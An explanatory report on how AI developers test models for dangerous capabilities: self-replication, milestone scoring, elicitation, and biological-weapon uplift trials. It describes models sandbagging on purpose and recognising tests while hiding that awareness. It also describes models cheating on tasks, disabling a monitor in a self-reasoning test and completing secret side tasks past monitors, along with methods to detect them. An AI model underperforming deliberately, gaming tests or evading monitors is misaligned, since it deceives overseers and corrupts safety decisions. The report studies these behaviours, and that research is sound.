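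The team limited that conclusion to the current generation of models. They warned that a model trained with 100 times the effective computing power might produce agents that could replicate, and that developers would have to test it during training to find out. Better software around the model could help an agent, because whether it gets stuck in loops or invents answers often depends on how people present the task. Fine-tuning could help too, even for purposes unrelated to replication. As a possible example, a pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task, while the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed four with nearly the same software. The public therefore probably got a model better at these tasks than the ones ARC had examined.

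### Why partial progress matters

A count of completed tasks leaves out most of what happened in these runs. In one failed phishing attempt, the agent took more than a hundred actions. It mistakenly researched someone with the same name as its target, wrote a personalised email and built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page, then got stuck signing up for web hosting. Another agent, whose run also counted as a failure, described the steps without doing any of them.

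Later models had the same problem. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on tasks such as loading an open-source language model on a cloud account. The model scored 0% across 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps. The score alone doesn't show whether it was one step short or ten. Barnes had said in 2023 that models could already do many of the basic components of making money, getting resources and copying themselves. They lacked the ability to string these components together, and a pass-or-fail score can't track how quickly they were gaining it.

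Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0 tried to measure this. In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which covered persuasion and deception, cyber security, self-proliferation (much the same ability that ARC had tested) and self-reasoning. They found early signs of dangerous capabilities but no strong ones. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from that July, described the tests:

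- For cyber security, an agent tried to solve capture-the-flag puzzles, which are deliberately vulnerable programs that people use for practice and entertainment.
- For persuasion, the model talked to human volunteers and tried to win their trust, keep up a lie or argue them into acting against their own interest.
- For self-proliferation, tasks included setting up an email account and building a product that people would pay for.
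- For self-reasoning, the model had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked its swearing. To succeed, it had to work out that the monitor existed and disable it.

Phuong said that the link between these tests and the real threats was still very rough, and that none of the tests was hard enough for a high score to justify radical action.

The team had three ways to measure how close a failing model came to completing a task. One was to split the task into milestones. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared position at each milestone, so that failure at the first doesn't stop them from testing the fourth. They then use the separate results to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. If the milestones are independent, that chance is the product of their success rates.

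Suppose a task has four milestones and a model passes each 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task in 0.3^4, or about 0.8%, of attempts. A later model that passes each milestone half the time will complete it in about 6%. In ten attempts at the whole task, the first model would most likely never succeed, and the second would never succeed slightly more than half the time, so the two could easily look the same. In ten attempts at each milestone, the first model would average about three successes and the second about five, so a developer could see the improvement while the model was still failing the whole task.

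The other two methods measure how much help a model needs. In one, a person chooses the best of several options that the model proposes. In the other, evaluators take a human solution and calculate how likely the model was to produce it. Both express the help in bits, the unit of information. Choosing one option from eight supplies three bits, and a solution that the model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing requires ten. Phuong hoped that the number of bits would fall fairly smoothly as models improved, so that evaluators could plot it over time and predict when a model would succeed unaided.

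### What a row of zeros is worth

Milestones help less when a model fails all of them. One of the tasks for Gemini 1.0 was to implement a research paper, and both versions tested, Pro and Ultra, failed every milestone in all ten unguided runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and works out what such a record can prove about what would happen if someone tried many times.

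The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Let p be the chance of passing each of k milestones, and B the total number of attempts at individual milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of eventually finishing is roughly Bp^k when p is small. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B. With four milestones and ten failures at each, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that the chance of finishing is at most 1% over 169 attempts in the first case. In the second, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. A real attacker can often save files and retry from the point of failure, so the second figure is probably closer to many of the threats that matter.

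Even these figures assume that an agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, and that it can't skip a milestone or find another route. Multiplying success rates can also give the wrong estimate when the results are linked. Suppose a model passes both milestones of a task whenever the user has found a good prompt, which happens 10% of the time, and otherwise fails both. Each milestone then has a 10% success rate, and multiplying them gives a 1% chance of completing the task, although the true chance is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite work by Højmark and colleagues which found that milestone estimates can understate success.

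### How fast the scores rose

DeepMind's partial scores did give a warning. Phuong reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came only two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, scored about 20% higher on most of the tests and about 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. When the team then spent a few weeks trying to raise the scores, it gained roughly another 30%. The original scores had therefore understated what the models could do by more than the difference between one model and the next. The amount of elicitation should be held constant when plotting a trend, since otherwise a rise may reflect more skilful testers. Phuong concluded that DeepMind needed harder tests and clear thresholds for action.

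Her team had also asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, when leading models would reach certain capability thresholds, which DeepMind calls critical capability levels. In late 2023, the forecasters gave dates of 2025 or 2027 for some of these levels.

Cyber security is the easiest of these areas to compare with later events. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level of its own framework. That would count as earlier than expected if the forecasters had said 2027 for cyber, but later if they had said 2025, and Phuong did not say in her talk which date applied to which ability. OpenAI's level also differs from DeepMind's. A fair check of the self-proliferation forecasts would need later models to attempt the same tasks with the same amount of help, but METR moved on to measuring the length of tasks a model can complete. The deadline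 for the 2027 forecasts has not yet passed.

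## Hidden ability: elicitation experiments and models that recognise a test

A low score can mean that the testers put in too little effort, as Google DeepMind found when it raised its Gemini scores by about 30% in a few weeks. It can also mean that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More work by the testers can fix the first problem, but it is less clear whether it can overcome sandbagging. Some of the best evidence on this comes from models that researchers trained to hide an ability.

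### How a weak test hides an ability

Testers can underestimate a model's ability in several ways. They may count refusals as failures, or withhold a tool that any real user would have, such as a program for analysing code. Their scaffold may give an agent no way to keep notes, so that it loses track of a long task. They may rely on prompts alone when a little further training would get the model to use what it already knows. They may also let the model try a task only once or twice.

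The effect of too few attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will see it fail 95% of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who lets it try 20 times succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Fourteen attempts are enough for a better than even chance, and 45 for a 90% chance.

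A model that averages a 5% success rate over 100 different tasks may have a 5% chance at each task, or it may always solve the same five and never the others. In the second case, making 20 attempts at a task doesn't help an attacker. Testers have to repeat each task to find out which is true. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. It is easy to tell whether an attack on a server got in, so failed attempts matter little. Someone who gets 20 different protocols for growing a pathogen needs the expertise to pick the right one, or has to try them in a laboratory. Repeated attempts therefore probably add more to the danger in cyber security than in biology.

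Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared elicitation methods by estimating the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of compute C does as well with a new method as an ordinary model trained with 5C, the gain is 5. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

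| Method | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | Cost of each answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on some benchmarks | 1 |
| Show it a few solved examples | More than 26 on one benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 |
| Ask it to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| Run it as an agent that plans and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 |
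| Generate 100 answers and submit the one a checking model rates highest | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers, so they had little confidence in any single figure. The gains are also mostly limited to particular kinds of task, whereas more training improves a model more generally. The figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built several of these methods into their products, so some of the gain is now part of a model's ordinary performance.

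Fine-tuning for these methods typically took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations could pay. A tenth of a percent of that is $50,000, about the budget of the would-be weapon maker in the Carnegie Endowment's example. He could afford fine-tuning at that price, but he would still need the model's weights or a service that let him fine-tune it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer to allow for improvements that other people make after a model's release.

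Elicitation remains difficult with newer models. The AI Security Institute finds that elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so last year's best prompt may no longer work well. In a pilot report on its model Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stated that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the model's sabotage capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough that no test would catch it, but often enough that it would happen at least once in a larger deployment. Anthropic judged the model to be clearly under-elicited on this test and put no confidence in the result.

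The institute also sees a use for the gap. If heavy elicitation has the same effect as several times more training, a well-elicited model today may be a cheap preview of what ordinary users will get from a later one. That would give more warning, provided testers put in the effort early.

### Models locked with a password

Normally nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding a known amount. They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to imitate one with 1 billion when the password was missing. They then tried to recover the hidden ability through further training without the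 password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

They began with demonstrations, meaning examples of tasks with good answers:

| Task | Number of problems | Result of training on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 3,837 | A few demonstrations bring the model close to its full score |
| Solve a mathematics problem | 12,500 | A few demonstrations bring the model close to its full score |
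| Explain what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | The score rises quickly but stays well short of the full score |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | Recovery takes a few hundred demonstrations |

On tasks that need long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more demonstrations because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. The shortfall on explaining faulty programs seems to come from the demonstrations. The locked model came very close to its full score when the team used explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate.

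Recovery also spread between subjects. After the team locked one model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations in one subject improved its performance in the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although the locks were weaker in that case. Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set were not very effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. Anthropic had tested the weapons-related and cyber abilities of Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such tests.

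Evaluators sometimes have no good examples but can tell a right answer from a wrong one, for instance by running a program to see if it works. In that case they can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. In one version, the team collected 640 answers from the locked model, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the ability on both programming tasks. It did worse on mathematics, because the weak model was so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward.

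This limit is severe when successes are rare. A model that gets 5% of its answers right will produce about 32 correct ones in each batch of 640. One that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will probably produce none in all 32,000 answers, so the training will have no correct answers to learn from.

A lock added by fine-tuning might be shallower than one that forms while a model is first learning. To check, the team trained very small models from scratch with the password in their data, on a toy task of applying simple functions to a row of digits. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

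The experiment shows that fine-tuning, often on very few examples, can recover a hidden ability that prompts alone do not reveal. Its main weakness is that a password is a simple rule. A real model might hold back for reasons that depend on the situation in much more complicated ways, and its hidden ability might be less well practised than those Greenblatt and colleagues specifically trained. The locked models also imitated a weak model, which gave reinforcement learning some correct answers to work with, whereas a model that was failing deliberately might give none.

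### What training-based elicitation assumes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on some dangerous tasks, tests it on others and gets a low score. The developer can treat that score as a ceiling on the model's ability only under certain assumptions about how a sandbagging model would respond to the training.

Training can correct a model that holds back on the test only if the model also holds back during training. With few tasks, the model may by chance hold back only on the test. Say a developer writes ten dangerous tasks and splits them at random, five for training and five for the test. If only one of the ten involves conspiring with another copy of the model, that task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test half. A model that hides only this ability would then never be trained to reveal it.

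Training a model to imitate answers written by people can also fail to reveal a hidden ability, because the model may distinguish their writing from its own. It could then predict the next word of a person's answer as well as it can, but still perform below its ability when it writes its own answers. Evaluators can make the distinction harder by splicing human passages into the model's writing. They can also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

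Training must also penalise the model for holding back. Any human examples it uses must be at least as good as the model's best work, and any human graders must be able to tell that work from something slightly worse. Both conditions will fail in some narrow areas before models surpass people in general. For example, a model might recognise the author of an anonymous account from the writing style, and a tester who couldn't do this could not demonstrate it. Even where people are competent, the model's best method may not be a human one, so imitating people could make the model perform worse.

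Finally, the training must remove the behaviour it penalises. A model that holds back on one task in a thousand barely lowers its average score, so training does little to discourage it, even though that task may be the one that matters. Reinforcement learning can also fail through exploration hacking, in which the model avoids its most promising strategies and so never gets rewarded for them. People can tell it which strategy to try and check that it does, but only if they know of a good one. Training may also fail to bring out an ability that only appears over a long task, such as learning on the job for a month. A model might even arrange its own workings so that training doesn't change its aims, which is called gradient hacking, but nobody knows whether this is possible.

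A developer could avoid most of these assumptions by showing that the model isn't sandbagging. The developer could be more confident of this if the model couldn't think of a way to sandbag, if its scores followed the trend of earlier models, and if it solved easy problems and failed hard ones. A model that hides only a few abilities may also leave a noticeable gap in its results, while one that hides many will probably have some of the sandbagging removed by the ordinary training that developers use to make it useful. This argument against sandbagging is fairly strong for programming, which developers work hard to improve. It is much weaker for unusual abilities, such as fooling a detector that reads the model's internal activity, because nobody knows what score to expect.

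### How well models recognise tests

A model must be able to recognise tests to hold back only on them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in 12 models. They assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about where a record came from. Their measure is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and would put about one pair in nine in the wrong order.

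Such measurements have an elicitation gap of their own. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08, so they chose questions for each model separately. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When asked about the motive behind a set of tasks that imitate professional work, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of them as tests, but when asked about their origin, it classed more than 89% as tests. The source of the real conversations matters too, because every model rated text written by Claude as more like real use than text written by Claude's rivals.

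*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 models with public weights, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. One kind can be detected only in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in each of six models, with a score above 0.7. The information is therefore present in the model, but the model may never use it.

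Models also mention tests without being asked. Li and colleagues report that the evaluation group Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming. Li and colleagues also report that the rate of such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model's failure to remark that it is being tested is poor evidence that it is unaware of the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who relied on the model's remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

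### Whether recognition lowers capability scores

These figures show that models can tell a test from real use fairly well, but not that they do worse on capability tests as a result. Li and colleagues did not examine how models act on what they recognise, and they describe their method as giving an upper limit on awareness. A model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, assuming it answers honestly.

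There is better evidence that recognising a test affects a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signs of recognising a test and changed its safety-related behaviour. Anthropic calls test recognition the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, which examine propensities. It ran most of the important assessments both with and without suppressing these internal signs, and drew heavily on records of real use. In February 2026 it considered the problem adequately managed for models at that level of capability, but expected it to remain a significant challenge.

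Anthropic also argues that a model inclined to sabotage has a clearer reason to hide that inclination than a model skilled in virology has to hide its skill. This is plausible for a model with no harmful aims, but it gives little reassurance about a model with harmful aims, which is the case that matters most. Safety policies now impose restrictions based on capability results, so such a model could gain from a low score.

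A model that recognises a capability test could score higher or lower as a result. It may cheat to raise its score, as models have on METR's tasks. There is also some direct evidence of deliberate failure. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites work in which leading models followed instructions to do badly on dangerous topics while keeping their general performance. It also cites a 2024 study in which some models underperformed strategically as part of wider scheming that nobody had asked for. Neither finding shows how often, if ever, recognising a test lowers the scores that developers rely on.

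Evaluators could check for sandbagging by running a dangerous-capability test twice, once normally and once with the model's internal signs of test awareness suppressed. A higher score the second time would be strong evidence of sandbagging. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because interfering with a model's internal activity may also make it less competent.

Until such evidence exists, the main reassurance is that models don't yet seem good enough at concealment to hide their abilities. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, and doubts that a model this unreliable could hide its aims across many tests. Anthropic also tested whether the model could complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task. The model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concedes that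 it did no fine-tuning for this test, so the model might have done better under other conditions, which weakens this part of the evidence that it can't hide its abilities.

Anthropic has since become somewhat less confident overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cyber security incidents.

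### Attempts to catch sandbagging

Psychologists have long had to detect patients who fake memory loss or other impairments, and some AI researchers have borrowed their method. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows none of the answers should get about 25% right. A much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions, someone guessing at random would get ten or fewer right less than once in a thousand tries.

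*Below-Chance Blindness* reports an attempt to apply this to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four positions, a model that always picks the second option scores 25%, the same as one that guesses, so the score alone does not show that the model is underperforming.

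The pattern of answers is still suspicious, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) investigates it by shuffling the options. The paper acknowledges that a sophisticated model could copy both the score and the spread of answers of a model that lacked the ability. It also cites work from 2025 that defeated detection methods based on accuracy alone. Another method adds random noise to a model's internal values. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may disrupt sandbagging and so raise the score of a model that is hiding an ability. Researchers had recovered some hidden abilities this way by 2024.

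*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) sets up a more demanding trial. A red team prepares five models, some of which it has trained to underperform under certain conditions, much like password-locked models. The others perform normally, and any of the five may have odd habits, such as switching languages, to trigger false alarms. A blue team must say which models are sandbagging, on which tests, and how confident it is. Including normal models lets the exercise measure false alarms as well as missed detections, which matters because a method that flags every weak model would be of little use to a developer.

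Anthropic has run similar exercises on its own auditing methods. In one, an automated auditor identified 7 of 10 models instructed to behave in unusual ways. One of the three it missed was passively sandbagging on research, which could be mistaken for ordinary weakness. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor found all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and did not wrongly flag either of the two harmless ones. But those three models had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The results suggest that auditors can find overt misbehaviour fairly reliably, but struggle when a model does a job less well than it could.

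### More effort than an attacker

Much of this would matter less if testers only had to put in more effort than a likely misuser. A hundred full-time specialists could probably get more out of a model than a lone terrorist. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the specialists can use it too, and the developer can repeat the tests for as long as it keeps control of the weights.

This reply seems right if the model makes a consistent effort. It replaces the vague question of whether testers have found everything with a comparison of skills, time and money.

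Testers who try harder than any misuser would can still miss an ability that a model hides on purpose. With a password-locked model, one ordinary prompt that contains the password can achieve more than a thousand clever prompts without it. For a sandbagging model, any sign that it is no longer being tested could serve as the password. Suppose such a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time in real use and never when it recognises a test. Testers could make any number of attempts and see no success, while an unskilled user who made 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one. If the danger is that the model acts on its own, comparing the testers' effort with a misuser's doesn't help, because there is no misuser.

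The reply still partly holds, because fine-tuning can unlock an ability even when the testers don't know what triggers it. The password experiments suggest that a few good examples may be enough, but as Barnett and Thiergart warned, nobody can supply examples of attacks that no human has discovered. A developer that relies on a low score from a model able to recognise tests should therefore disclose the examples it fine-tuned the model on before the test, and how they compare with the level of ability it claims to have ruled out.

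## Biological weapons: from question tests to a laboratory trial

A model that does well on a biology test may still be of little help to someone trying to make a weapon. That person also has to grow and handle living material, and much of that skill comes only with practice. Evaluators have used question tests, planning exercises that compare people with and without a model, and finally real laboratory work. The laboratory work most closely resembles the real threat but takes by far the longest.

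### OpenAI's uplift study of 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure uplift. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks, one for each stage of an attack from first idea to release. Biosecurity specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

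GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

That conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's statistical method. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false positive even if the model makes no difference. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so in a study with ten comparisons each result has to reach 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. Walsh (2024) reports that critics of the study objected mainly to this correction. One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called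 it needless and added that groups of 25 people were far too small to show that GPT-4 had no effect.

The critics were right that the result was not reassuring. A correction of this kind reduces false alarms while increasing misses, and as OpenAI pointed out, a miss is usually the worse mistake in a test for a dangerous capability. But a statistically significant result would not have shown that the model was dangerous either, because nobody knew whether an extra 0.88 points out of ten would make an attack more likely to succeed.

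The two groups also used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students' results therefore partly reflect GPT-4's safety training instead of its ability, and the students were closer to the amateurs that safety planners worry about.

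OpenAI had not expected dangerous instructions to be so easy to find online without a model. Yet biological terrorism has been rare, so OpenAI suspected that the real obstacles were access to a laboratory and the expertise to work in one. A written test can't measure how much a model helps with either.

### Models that outscore virologists

Question sets became harder over the next year. In 2025, the biosecurity group SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, the test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

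Experts averaged only 22.1% on the full test. In the strictest version, each question comes with several statements, and a test-taker must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had already beaten that average, so Anthropic declared the test saturated a few months after it appeared. But Anthropic had judged 3.7 Sonnet safe enough to release without stricter protections against weapons misuse. On another set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, every model OpenAI compared beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o from 2024, which OpenAI had not classed as highly capable in biology. Neither company treated outscoring the experts as proof that a model was dangerous.

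They had good reason not to. Experts write these questions in technical language. A model that answers them well would be useful to another expert, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. By mid-2025, leading models scored too high on the VCT for the results to be reassuring.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. A model crosses the threshold for these protections if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

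Anthropic published most of the evidence in the system card for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released under its ordinary protections:

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon | Risk acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significantly higher from 5 times | 2.53 | 1.70 |
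| First long virology task, within five attempts | Capability absent below 50%, present above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, within five attempts | Same | 72% | 64% |
| 33 questions on weapons knowledge | Beat the experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Match the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift, which is the ratio of these scores, was about 2.5. This was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but too close for Anthropic to be confident. Everyone in the trial also made at least one mistake serious enough to make the plan fail.

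A ratio from groups this small is very uncertain. Anthropic reported both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. The uplift would be 1.3 if the true averages were 38% for the control group and 50% for the Opus group, and 6.3 if they were 12% and 76%. Those combinations are extreme, but they show that the trial could not reliably place Opus 4 on either side of the criteria. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, so no model could have reached the upper criterion of 5. The trial could therefore reassure Anthropic, but on this measure it could not have shown that a model was dangerous.

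The results on the long virology tasks were more worrying, because Opus 4 passed the upper criterion on one of them. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. They said both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The case for leaving Sonnet 4 under weaker protections also had gaps. Its scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle range, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. The planning trial provided some of that evidence, but Anthropic had run it on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

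According to its announcement, Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required them for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. The company had seen some improvement on weapons-related tasks in 3.7 Sonnet, and decided after that launch to have the protections ready for its next leading model. The protections included separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block help with biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy a large model. Anthropic released Opus 4 while still testing it, and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out not to need them. It also observed that models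 take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. It later called this problem a "zone of ambiguity" and changed its policy because of it.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. The company treated the system as having "High" capability, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

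The test results were mixed. On the 350 virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It also failed to solve the hardest VCT questions that SecureBio gave it. Its clearest advantage was in finding and combining information from obscure publications. SecureBio chose ten very difficult questions that depended on this, and ChatGPT agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

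OpenAI also invited seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and the system made errors that could set a partly trained person back by months. The experts were most worried about resourceful, persistent novices.

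OpenAI reached this decision without a single decisive result, reasoning that its earlier models had already been on the verge of High and that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a large enough jump to act on. In Fortune (2025), an OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without the safeguards, although the company couldn't be sure they were necessary. OpenAI repeated this explanation almost word for word when it released GPT-5 in August.

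### Eight weeks in a laboratory

While the two companies were making these decisions, a research group called Active Site was running a much more realistic test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related subject. From late June to late August 2025, they came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions.

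The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Together they imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

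An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and AI models. The second group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the usual safety filters. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

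Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is too small to show whether the models helped or hindered, since two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also split four tasks into 22 smaller steps, much as Google DeepMind had used milestones for Gemini. On 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. AI models therefore seem to have helped people get started and get further, even though few of them finished.

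In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task unaided, about 28 would complete it with AI at the central estimate, with a range from about 15 to about 52 across the interval. Because the interval includes 1, which means no effect, the trial can't rule out that the models made no difference or lowered the success rate. It also can't rule out that they more than doubled it. The analysis put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

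The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. With the low success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Whether the trial was large enough depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need roughly 440 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and about 45 per group for a fivefold rise. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not make ordinary novices five times as likely to succeed, but poor evidence about smaller effects.

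### Why high scores did not carry over

The same models that outscored virologists on written tests gave novices little measurable help, partly because the models made mistakes the novices couldn't catch. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the other group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

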